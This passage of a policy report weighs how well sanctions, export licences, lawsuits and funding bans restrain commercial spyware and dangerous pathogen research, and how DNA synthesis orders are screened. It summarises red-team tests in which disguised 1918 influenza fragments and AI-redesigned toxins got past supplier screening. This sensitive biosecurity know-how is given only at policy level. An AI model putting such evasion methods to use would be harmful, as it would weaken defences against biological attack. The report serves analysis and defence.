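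The sanctions seem to have disrupted Predator only briefly. Recorded Future, a security company that tracks the servers used to deliver spyware, saw Predator's activity fall after the group's exposure and the first sanctions. By September 2024 the company had found new servers, and in 2025 it reported a previously unknown customer in Mozambique. In December 2025, the month of the delistings, Google's threat researchers wrote that Intellexa had evaded the restrictions and was thriving. They linked Intellexa to 15 of the roughly 70 zero-days that one Google team had discovered in use since 2021. Google also warned several hundred people in countries including Pakistan, Egypt and Saudi Arabia that Predator's customers had targeted them.

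### Licences for hacking tools

Export licensing is the oldest restriction on this trade. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, now 42, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export each member will control under its own law. In December 2013 the group added tools connected with "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a device's defences to take data or change how the device runs.

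The members controlled the systems that create, deliver and command intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. They left out the software itself, because otherwise a victim who flew abroad with an infected phone would have been exporting it. The controls still covered a lot of legitimate work. Security researchers write programs that break into computers to test their defences, and on a broad reading of the controls, explaining how to exploit a flaw counts as sharing technology for developing intrusion software.

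In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada. Researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign company or discuss one with a colleague abroad. Google said it might have to request thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and abandoned the draft.

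In the terms of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, the draft had a very high false-positive rate, because a handful of companies sold spyware to governments while thousands of people shared information about flaws to get them fixed. Delay would have harmed the people reporting flaws more, since a flaw stays dangerous until the software's maker learns of it.

The restriction on the capability became workable after governments added limits on users. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted disclosing security flaws and responding to cyber incidents. The United States brought its own rule into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the international agreement. The rule exempts most exports and keeps the licence requirement mainly for particular countries and for government buyers in some of them.

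European countries adopted the controls sooner, and the results there depended on the licensing office. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of the Milan spyware company Hacking Team. The firm was sold in 2019 and became Memento Labs, and in 2025 the security company Kaspersky identified new spyware made by Memento. Germany was harsher on the Munich firm FinFisher. Prosecutors suspected it of selling spyware to Turkey without a licence and seized its accounts, and it went into insolvency in 2022. Prosecutors charged four former managers the next year. Greece, by contrast, admitted in 2022 that it had licensed the export of Predator spyware to Madagascar.

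### Israel's shorter list

Most of the best-known spyware firms began in Israel, where the defence ministry must approve their exports. In November 2021, weeks after the United States added NSO to its Entity List, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the ministry had cut the list of countries where firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and Morocco were among those removed.

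Israel's restriction was probably the most consequential one on sellers, because Israel could stop a sale of Pegasus, whereas an American listing makes it harder for NSO to buy servers. NSO's own figures are consistent with an effect. The company reported 60 customers in 40 countries in 2021 and 56 in 31 countries two years later. Losing nearly a quarter of its countries but few customers is what one would expect if NSO had to leave some markets and sold more to agencies in the rest.

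A shorter list doesn't prevent abuse in the 37 countries that remained on it, which included Italy. It also doesn't bind firms based elsewhere, such as Intellexa, and it gives Israeli specialists a reason to move. Several have set up companies in Barcelona in recent years, though the climate and European customers may also have attracted them.

### WhatsApp's lawsuit

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019, alleging that NSO had used WhatsApp's service to send Pegasus to about 1,400 devices. NSO argued that it shared the immunity of the foreign governments it worked for, much as Clearview now argues in Britain. A US appeals court rejected that argument in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

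In December 2024 a federal judge in California found NSO liable for breaking computer crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury then awarded about $168 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages. In October 2025 the judge cut the total to about $4 million because the punitive damages were far too large compared with the proven losses of about $445,000. But she also issued a permanent injunction barring NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users.

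NSO had told the court that such an injunction could put it out of business. Its appeal was still pending in May 2026. NSO's warning suggests that the injunction matters more than the money. An owner with enough cash can pay a fine, but the injunction takes away one of the main routes into a phone for every customer at once. However, it covers only NSO and only one messaging service. Unlike a government, WhatsApp also had technical evidence of the attacks from its own servers and no diplomatic reason to drop the matter.

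### The Pall Mall code

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring states, companies and campaigners together on commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a code of practice for states. Governments that support the code say they will control exports, keep their own use lawful and supervised, favour responsible sellers when they buy, and help victims. The code is voluntary and has no inspectors or penalties.

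Twenty-one states supported the code at first, including Greece, Hungary, Italy and Poland, which have all had spyware scandals. Israel, where many leading sellers are based, did not. Support from states with such scandals has some value, because their courts and opposition can cite the code as a standard the government has endorsed. But a state can support the code and keep spying on journalists, and it is hard to find a purchase or sale that the code has stopped.

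### Did the restrictions raise costs?

Defenders of the American measures claim that they made the spyware business more expensive and less attractive. NSO is their best example. Investors valued it at about $1 billion in 2019. After the United States put it on a trade blacklist, NSO laid off about 100 people, its lenders took control, and an American group reportedly bought it for only tens of millions of dollars. Paragon, which was never blacklisted, reportedly sold for $500 million up front a year before NSO's sale.

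The comparison overstates the effect of the listing. NSO also had heavy debts, lawsuits from WhatsApp and Apple, a scandal covered by many newspapers and fewer countries to sell to. These problems came close together, so nobody can properly separate their effects. Still, buyers were willing to pay hundreds of millions for phone-hacking technology, so a large part of the difference must come from NSO's reputation and legal troubles, to which the listing contributed.

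The firms that lost most had kept the same name and had something to lose in a country whose government wanted to punish them. QuaDream, a smaller Israeli company that was not on the Entity List, reportedly closed in 2023, days after the Citizen Lab and Microsoft exposed its spyware. Publicity may therefore do as much harm as a sanction. Candiru had changed its registered name four times before the Commerce Department listed it. In 2025 Recorded Future found servers for its spyware still running, some apparently linked to Saudi Arabia.

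*Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024), a study for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, mapped 435 entities involved in the spyware trade across 42 countries. Only 49 of them sold spyware, and the rest were investors, suppliers, subsidiaries, holding companies and named individuals. Google counted about 40 sellers in the same year. The study also described firms regularly changing their names and moving between jurisdictions. The 2025 edition listed 561 entities in 46 countries, although part of the increase comes from better searching.

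| What was counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| NSO's customers, by its own account | 60 in 40 countries (2021) | 56 in 31 countries (2023) |
| Countries with access to commercial hacking tools, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | More than 80 (2023) | About 100 (2026) |
| Entities in the Atlantic Council's map | 435 in 42 countries (2024) | 561 in 46 countries (2025) |

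The British figures are the closest thing to a measure of spyware's spread, and they have risen. The two estimates may not count quite the same thing, since the earlier one covered purchases over a decade. But the later estimate would be unlikely to be higher if the restrictions had shrunk the market.

The evidence from zero-days is similar. Google attributed 35 of the 72 zero-days found in attacks on its products between 2014 and 2023 to commercial sellers. In 2024 the sellers accounted for eight of the 34 zero-days that Google could trace to a culprit, across all companies' products. For 2025, Google for the first time attributed more zero-days to them than to governments' own espionage groups. These counts include only the zero-days that somebody caught, so a lower count may mean that the attackers hid better, as Google suspected when the number for commercial sellers fell in 2024.

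Ways to hack an iPhone have become more expensive. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for one, compared with about $3 million five years earlier. Better phone security probably explains most of the increase, because sanctions on Intellexa don't make an iPhone harder to hack. Quintin advised people worried about ICE to install updates and turn on their phone's strictest security mode. Those steps protect users in any country, whatever agreements its government has signed.

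Sanctions raised costs for particular firms, but the claim that they did so across the industry is much weaker. Demand comes from governments, which can license a seller, shelter it or become its customer. Persuading investors that spyware is a bad investment would take years of steady pressure, and American pressure has already eased. Investors in 2026 can see that Paragon's buyer reportedly paid half a billion dollars, and that three of the people sanctioned over Predator were off the list in less than two years.

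## Did funding bans stop dangerous pathogen research?

American funding bans have delayed or ended some dangerous experiments on viruses, but only in laboratories that rely on federal money. The same experiments remain legal for anyone with other funding. The government has issued five sets of rules since 2014, one of which never took effect. It has published too little to show how much risky work continued under them.

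The disputed experiments are a small part of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The argument began in 2011, when two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made a bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Supporters say such work shows which changes in natural viruses to watch for and helps vaccine makers prepare. Opponents say that an accident or deliberate misuse could start a pandemic, and that safer methods could be as useful.

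A funding ban works like a user ban because it binds only those who take the money. But a scientist can escape a funding rule by finding another sponsor, whereas a city police department can't escape a ban on police use by ceasing to be a police department. Finding another sponsor is hard for most scientists, since NIH is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. Still, the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The estimate doesn't show how much of that research makes a pathogen more dangerous.

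### The pause of 2014

On October 17, 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for some experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause covered projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It did not cover studies of naturally occurring viruses unless the tests were likely to have the same effect.

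The pause was less strict than a ban. The U.S. Government (2014) explained a month later, in answers to common questions, that it had stopped the work it paid for by contract but had only asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. It could still put pressure on grantees because the pause also applied to continuation funding, as NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) confirmed.

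NIH first identified 18 projects and asked the scientists leading them to assess whether the pause applied. The list changed as NIH discussed the projects with them. Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* reports that 21 studies lost funding. The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. When the pause ended, only some of the influenza and MERS studies were still on hold, so NIH had presumably released others, either through exemptions or by deciding that the pause did not cover them.

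The pause did change what some laboratories did. *Research Reviews*, a page from the federal health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes two projects that won funding after review in 2013 and then fell under the pause, so the money went to other research within the same awards. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the bird flu studies, told CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre in Minnesota, that his team had been studying related questions without live virus and would now propose experiments it could not do during the pause (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*).

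The government had planned to finish within a year, but the pause lasted three years and two months. By then some of the halted research was out of date.

### Did the pause push the work to Wuhan?

In June 2014, more than four months before the pause, NIH began a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China on bat coronaviruses. This grant is central to the claim, often made, that the pause drove this research to the Wuhan institute, where it may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic. The pause cannot be the reason NIH funded the grant, because the grant came first. Moving an NIH project abroad would not have avoided the pause either, because the rule applied to federal money wherever scientists spent it. Work in Wuhan with Chinese money was outside US funding rules both before and during the pause.

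A more serious complaint is that the pause should have stopped the EcoHealth experiments but did not. Two years into the pause, NIH managers sent some of the proposed experiments to an internal committee that decided what counted as gain-of-function research. The committee let them go ahead, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. The proposals included work on MERS, one of the viruses named in the pause.

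The published dispute is mostly about a study in which altered versions of a bat coronavirus infected human cells. Critics say the pause should have covered the study, and that the study should later have gone through the review system that replaced the pause. Defenders reply that the original virus could also infect human cells, so the scientists had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that neither rule applied. The wording allows both views because the test depended on what someone could reasonably have expected before the experiment, and because it concerned spread between mammals, which a result in human cells does not settle.

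Official reviews have not settled the origin of the pandemic. In December 2024 the majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus had likely emerged from a laboratory or research-related accident. The minority wrote in a separate report that the subcommittee had not identified the origin and that a natural one remained plausible. Even if the majority is right, that would not show that the pause moved any research to Wuhan. If NIH made a mistake, it was in deciding which research its own rule covered.

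The briefing for Congress treats it as a real risk that researchers who lose funding might move to countries with fewer restrictions or to private companies. But the clearest examples from the pause are of scientists who waited or worked on something else.

### Four reviews in seven years

In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), began reviewing risky proposals before funding them. Funding agencies had to refer any project "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use a pathogen enhanced in ways that could cause a pandemic. The reviewers made a nonbinding recommendation based on eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work equally well.

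Very few proposals reached the HHS review group. NIH (2019) reported that the group had reviewed two and found both acceptable with changes. By January 2023 the total was three, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. ASPR counts four over the system's whole life. HHS was the only department that set up such a review, although the White House guidance was meant for every agency that funded this kind of work.

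Supporters of the system argued that few projects of this kind existed, so existing oversight was enough. Alternatively, funders may have referred too few projects for review. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the policy was unclear and had gaps. The auditors recommended a documented standard for "reasonably anticipated", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. That phrase decided whether a proposal needed extra review, but it had no agreed meaning. The HHS inspector general also found that NIH needed to improve its oversight of this research (Fera, *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research*, 2023).

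Funders had a reason to read the phrase narrowly. A proposal could go to the review group only after NIH's own reviewers had judged it scientifically sound, so referring it meant delaying a project the agency wanted to fund.

The criteria were also open to interpretation. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long pressed for stricter control, told CIDRAP in 2017 that the requirement that there be no safer alternative might always be met. Only a dangerous experiment can establish for certain whether a particular natural strain could easily evolve to spread between mammals, so a scientist who asks that question can always say that no safer method would answer it. Lipsitch thought the question was not very useful, because every strain is different.

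Outsiders could not check these judgements because HHS kept the reviews confidential. HHS planned to publish links to approved projects, but the website that held this information later went offline. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS still did not reveal how many of its projects involved potentially dangerous altered pathogens.

### The policy that never took effect

In May 2024 the White House published a replacement policy that merged the pandemic rules with older ones on dual-use research and covered more pathogens. Lipsitch gave it an A minus for clarity but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, New York Times, 2024).

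Research institutions had a year to prepare for the new policy, which was due to begin on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement took 441 days. The executive order also called for new rules on screening DNA orders.

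In the meantime NIH had to apply the order directly. It announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would take no new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In June 2025 NIH terminated support for such research by foreign bodies in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended support for the rest. These measures also covered collaborations that received no NIH money. Scientists had 13 days to report any work that met the definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'*.

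Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, then removed the ones they judged did not qualify. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them and ordered a temporary pause for everything on the original list. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reprints an account in which NIH calls the staff's assessment inappropriate.

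Removing the staff's discretion greatly widened the rule. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis and other diseases, reported more than 40 suspended awards, including at least 22 on tuberculosis. Memoli had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. By comparison, the 2014 pause had begun with 18 projects on three kinds of virus. Insiders who decide what a rule covers can leave out dangerous projects, but without their judgement, the 2025 suspension stopped a good deal of work on tuberculosis, which nobody had mentioned in the original controversy.

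### What the July 2026 policy forbids

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for two kinds of research. The first is dangerous gain-of-function research, defined as experiments that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and are capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, defeating a vaccine or treatment, changing which species a pathogen infects, and bringing back an extinct pathogen. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), written for a federation of scientific societies, explains that earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens. The new test can apply to any pathogen.

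A wider class, "potential" dangerous research, covers experiments that could lead to one of these outcomes and do serious harm. Agencies may fund them only after an independent review body checks that the work, with any necessary changes, is not of the prohibited kind. Under the 2017 system, reviewers could approve work involving an enhanced pathogen if they judged the benefits worth the risk. The newer policy keeps some of that judgement in a footnote, under which reviewers should weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against the potential harm.

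The second prohibition depends on who does the research and where, so it is a user ban in the strict sense. Agencies may not fund any life sciences research in a "country of concern", or by a listed institution or person anywhere outside the United States, however harmless the experiment. Before funding potentially threatening research in other countries with weak oversight, an agency must assess the risk and the institution's ability to manage it.

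For a violation, an institution can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years, and a scientist's violation can count as the employer's. Recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's payments. This term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from people who obtain federal money by deceit.

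Scientists still make the first judgement about their own work, but now they must put it in writing. Their institution certifies the application, and the funding agency checks it. Each year, the review body may audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project is not covered, chosen at random. These audits could be a stronger check than relying on referrals, but the body doesn't have to carry them out. A scientist whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Because laboratories can also lose funding for failing to recognise such research, cautious scientists may report or abandon work that the policy would allow.

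The policy takes effect in stages. Agencies have until October 18, 2026 to create the review body and until November 17 to issue guidance to institutions, which is why CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported a mid-November start. Institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up their own review committees. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects flagged in 2025 stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist.

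### Research without federal money

The prohibition applies only to federal funding. However, a university that receives any federal money for life sciences must check all its research against the policy's definitions, including work that a company or foundation pays for. Each year it must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous projects with non-federal funding. It does not have to stop them, although the government strongly encourages it to plan how to do so. The university could therefore obey the policy and still host an experiment that the government refuses to fund, unless another law forbids it.

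For a company with no federal money, even reporting is voluntary. The only pressure to comply is a warning that ignoring the policy may affect the company's chances of getting federal funding or contracts later. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation. A working group is to explore what to do about private funding. Criminal limits on possessing certain pathogens already apply regardless of who funds the research, but they govern who may hold a pathogen more than which experiments are allowed.

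The reports could at least show how much risky work happens outside federal funding, which no earlier system did. They will go to the funding agencies, which must protect them as confidential business information where appropriate and will pass information on to the White House, so the public may learn little from them.

The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research exempts purely computational work, unless it involves a listed country, institution or person. A scientist may use software to design a new form of a pathogen, but the policy applies once a federal proposal includes plans to make it. The White House will also convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI, but is not banning that work (Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)).

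### Do broad definitions stop vaccine and surveillance work?

Scientists' main objection is that broad definitions cover research that protects people. The American Society for Microbiology said the 2026 policy's categories would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect, prevent and treat illness.

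MERS shows why they worry. As Discover explained in 2017, the natural virus did not infect the small animals used to test drugs, so researchers had to adapt it to them. Changing which species a pathogen infects is one of the seven listed outcomes, so whether such a project could go ahead would depend on the second condition, that it could cause serious harm to society. Reviewers may disagree about that.

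The government replies that it does not intend to impede basic or applied research, and that the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the new policy as "a single, clear standard" in place of several complex and subjective ones. Researchers facing an emergency can also get a review within 30 days instead of the usual target of 90.

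These assurances depend on how officials apply the definitions, and the suspended tuberculosis awards give scientists a reason to doubt them. The 2026 policy may work better because it has a specialist review body, which NIH lacked in the summer of 2025. Lipsitch cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, but after the 2026 policy came out, he said that officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

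An explicit exemption would reassure scientists but could become a loophole. The 2017 system exempted surveillance, meaning the collection and sequencing of pathogens to track them. Tom Inglesby, who directs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, called this a potentially serious weakness, because a new strain is no less dangerous when someone makes it for surveillance.

### Four regimes in twelve years

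| Rule | In force | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pause | October 2014 to December 2017 | The HHS review system |
| HHS review system | December 2017 to May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 |
| 2024 policy | Never | Executive Order 14292, one day before it was due to begin |
| Suspension under Executive Order 14292 | Since May 2025 | The 2026 policy, once agencies are ready to apply it |
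| 2026 policy | In stages since July 2026 | The White House must review it at least every four years |

Presidents and their agencies made all of these rules without new legislation, so the next administration could undo them just as quickly. Institutions spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy and never used it, and a scientist planning a five-year project cannot know which rules will apply at the end.

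Funding conditions can last for decades. Nearly 50 years ago, NIH introduced safety guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources. Any institution that takes NIH money for this research must follow them in all such work, including projects NIH does not fund. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biological hazards. The guidelines probably lasted because they mainly cover how to work safely, so laboratories have little reason to fight them. Agreement on a rule that forbids whole lines of research is harder to maintain, especially since the pandemic made the subject partisan.

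A statute would be harder to reverse. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced a bill to create an independent board that would decide whether agencies may fund high-risk research. This would take the decision away from the agencies that want the work done, but the board would review only federal funding.

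## Do controls on pathogens and DNA orders work better than funding bans?

American rules on who may hold dangerous pathogens have covered more laboratories than the funding bans, because they apply to private companies as well as to universities with federal grants. They have also lasted much longer, working in much the same way since 2003. They do less against trusted insiders and unlisted organisms, and nothing about foreign governments. Checks on orders of synthetic DNA could close part of the gap, but most suppliers failed a test reported in 2024, and the latest American screening requirement is itself a condition of federal funding.

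### Registered laboratories and restricted persons

In 1995 an Ohio laboratory technician with white supremacist links bought plague bacteria by mail. Owning them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over the order. The next year Congress ordered controls on shipments, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it extended the controls to possession.

These controls cover select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The list includes the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease. Anyone who wants to keep one must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, describe the work, name the staff and pass an inspection.

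The U.S. Code requires registered laboratories to give access to select agents only to people with a legitimate need, and to refuse "restricted persons", who include people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, users of illegal drugs and people in the country unlawfully. The law therefore combines a user ban with a capability restriction, and the FBI checks every applicant against the ban. This ban is harder to get around than a city's ban on police face searches. A detective in Austin needed only an email to borrow a neighbouring force's software, whereas a laboratory needs federal approval each time it sends a select agent to another laboratory.

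The Federal Select Agent Program published these figures for 2024:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered bodies | 230 |
| People approved for access at year's end | 8,902 |
| Applicants refused as restricted persons | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |
| Bodies referred for possible fines | 1 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |

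Seven of the 18 restricted persons were in the country unlawfully and six had convictions. Four appealed, and all lost.

None of the 273 releases in 2024 made anyone ill. The term covers any spill, needle injury or animal bite that may have exposed a worker. Unregistered bodies, such as clinical laboratories that find a listed organism in a patient's sample, reported 190 of the releases. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping problems, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the ninth.

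The absence of suspensions may mean that most laboratories comply, as the programme concludes, or that inspectors would rather help a laboratory than punish it. An earlier failure is a reason for caution. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, mistakenly shipped live anthrax spores to nearly 200 laboratories over about a decade. In 2015 a private company, rather than an inspector, discovered the mistake when it found live anthrax in a supposedly dead sample it had received.

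### The problem of the approved insider

Letters containing anthrax killed five people and infected 17 others in autumn 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who researched anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland. Ivins died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

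If the FBI was right about Ivins, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history came from someone with permission to handle the material. He kept his access for several years after the restricted-person checks began. Those checks cover legal facts such as convictions, so they can miss a scientist who is planning an attack but has a clean record. A panel of behavioural experts concluded in 2011 that Ivins's medical records contained enough to disqualify him.

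The government responded with Executive Order 13546 of 2010 (reproduced by CustomsMobile), which created a shorter list of the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered bodies were approved for Tier 1 agents. Since 2012, laboratories have had to assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access to these agents, and watch for warning signs afterwards. This should catch more than a database search, but it depends on colleagues reporting people they know and like. The record of no thefts is also weak evidence about insiders. Microbes can be regrown from a small sample, so a matching stock count is weaker evidence against theft than it would be for uranium.

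### What horsepox showed about naming an organism

Variola, the virus that causes smallpox, is subject to the strictest possession rule. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, countries destroyed their stocks of the virus or sent them to one of two approved laboratories, in Atlanta and Russia. Yet in 2014, staff clearing a storage room on a government research campus near Washington found forgotten vials of variola from the 1950s, some with live virus.

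American law also makes it a crime to acquire or make variola without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The 2004 statute extends to derivatives that contain more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that this arguably covers vaccinia, the much milder virus used in smallpox vaccine. DNA manufacturers worried that filling an ordinary order might be a serious felony. A federal advisory board recommended repeal in 2006, but the law is still in force.

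In January 2018 the Canadian virologist David Evans and colleagues published an account of building horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Tonix, an American drug company that hoped to develop a smallpox vaccine, paid for the work. Horsepox was not on any list of regulated pathogens, but it belongs to the same family as variola, the smallpox virus. Scientists had thought it infeasible to make such large viruses this way. According to Epstein and colleagues, many molecular biologists could use the method.

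None of the rules described so far covered the project. American funding conditions did not apply to private money spent in Canada, and the pathogen lists did not include horsepox. Critics said that the world already had smallpox vaccines and that the paper made a return of the disease more likely. Evans argued that governments needed proof that the danger was real. American officials did begin to review their guidance on DNA orders in 2018, but the review stalled, restarted in 2020 and produced new guidance only in 2023.

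The two cases show how hard it is to decide which organisms to restrict. A rule that names one organism misses a harmless relative that people can use to learn the same skill, while a rule based on similarity may also restrict the vaccine. Regulators can add names as they learn more. The select agent list now includes viruses made by putting certain SARS genes into the virus that causes COVID-19, but someone had to foresee that experiment before regulators could list the viruses.

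Exemptions create another gap. In 2009 a University of Chicago researcher died after infection with a weakened plague strain that the select agent rules did not cover. The programme can therefore still report that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents since the programme began.

### A treaty that bans a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, commits its members never to develop, produce or keep microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Because this is a use ban rather than a list of banned pathogens, it covers pathogens that nobody has made yet. But the same culture may be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant, so an outsider would have to work out what its owner intends.

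The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon began vastly expanding its secret weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a breach, but the treaty gave it no right to inspect, and outside scientists disagreed about the evidence. Defectors revealed the programme from 1989 onwards, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

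Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence and drug company secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts this outcome for a technology that is widely used and whose military and civilian versions look alike.

The treaty may still restrain some governments, since no state now openly claims a right to biological weapons, but no one can measure how many programmes it has prevented. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), American intelligence agencies have reported biological weapons threats from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea since 2022.

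### How suppliers check a DNA order

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA online from suppliers that make and ship it. Suppliers that screen orders check both the sequence and the buyer. Software compares the requested sequence with databases of known organisms, and if the closest match is a dangerous pathogen or toxin, a person reviews the order. The supplier also confirms who the customer is and, for a worrying sequence, asks what it is for, because a vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order something that would be alarming from a stranger.

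DNA manufacturers began screening orders voluntarily. In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name and a London house address to buy a short piece of smallpox virus DNA, designed to pose little risk. Three years later five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on common checks. Around the same time, two large manufacturers proposed a faster and cheaper screening method without human review, but withdrew it within months after critics called it less effective than the screening many firms already did. The American government issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

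Screening DNA orders is most useful for viruses that no longer circulate, since their DNA may be the only starting material available. It is less useful for organisms that occur naturally. In 2024 the Select Agent Program received 1,484 reports of listed agents found in patients, animals, food and other samples. Sceptics also point out that buying DNA is only the first step, and that making a working pathogen takes practical skill.

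### Two tests of the screeners

In 2024 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled its orders for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. The team had consulted the FBI, and the fragments were harmless as shipped. The buyer was an organisation that does no laboratory work, which a careful customer check might have revealed.

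The team was deliberately trying to get past screening, and a less informed buyer might fail, so the result doesn't show that screening is useless. The test was still fair, because anyone planning an attack has a strong reason to disguise an order. It also showed the limits of a voluntary system in which suppliers mostly vouched for themselves.

In the second test, published in Science in 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a group led by Microsoft scientists, used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 toxins and other proteins of concern, changing the sequence while trying to keep the function. They then ran more than 70,000 of these designs through four pieces of screening software. The software recognised the natural versions well but missed many of the redesigned ones.

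The group worked with the programs' makers on a fix before publishing. Afterwards the programs caught, on average, about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. The remaining 3% could matter because AI can produce many variants, but nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so it is unknown how many would have been dangerous. The group also restricted access to the most sensitive data, and a biosecurity nonprofit decides who may see it.

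A small number of software makers could fix this weakness in months, whereas the failures of 2024 were spread over dozens of companies, each with its own staff and habits. The software makers will need to repeat the fix as design tools improve. Mehta and Hopkins warn that screening based on fixed lists may quickly become obsolete, and they favour official tests of what each program can detect. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, tried by Google DeepMind, which puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins that a screener could recognise. The mark would help identify designs from cooperative developers' tools, but someone with bad intentions could choose a tool that doesn't add it.

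### What the law requires now

| Place | Legal status in late 2026 | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy issued on November 5, 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and the suppliers they buy from |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| European Union | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue |

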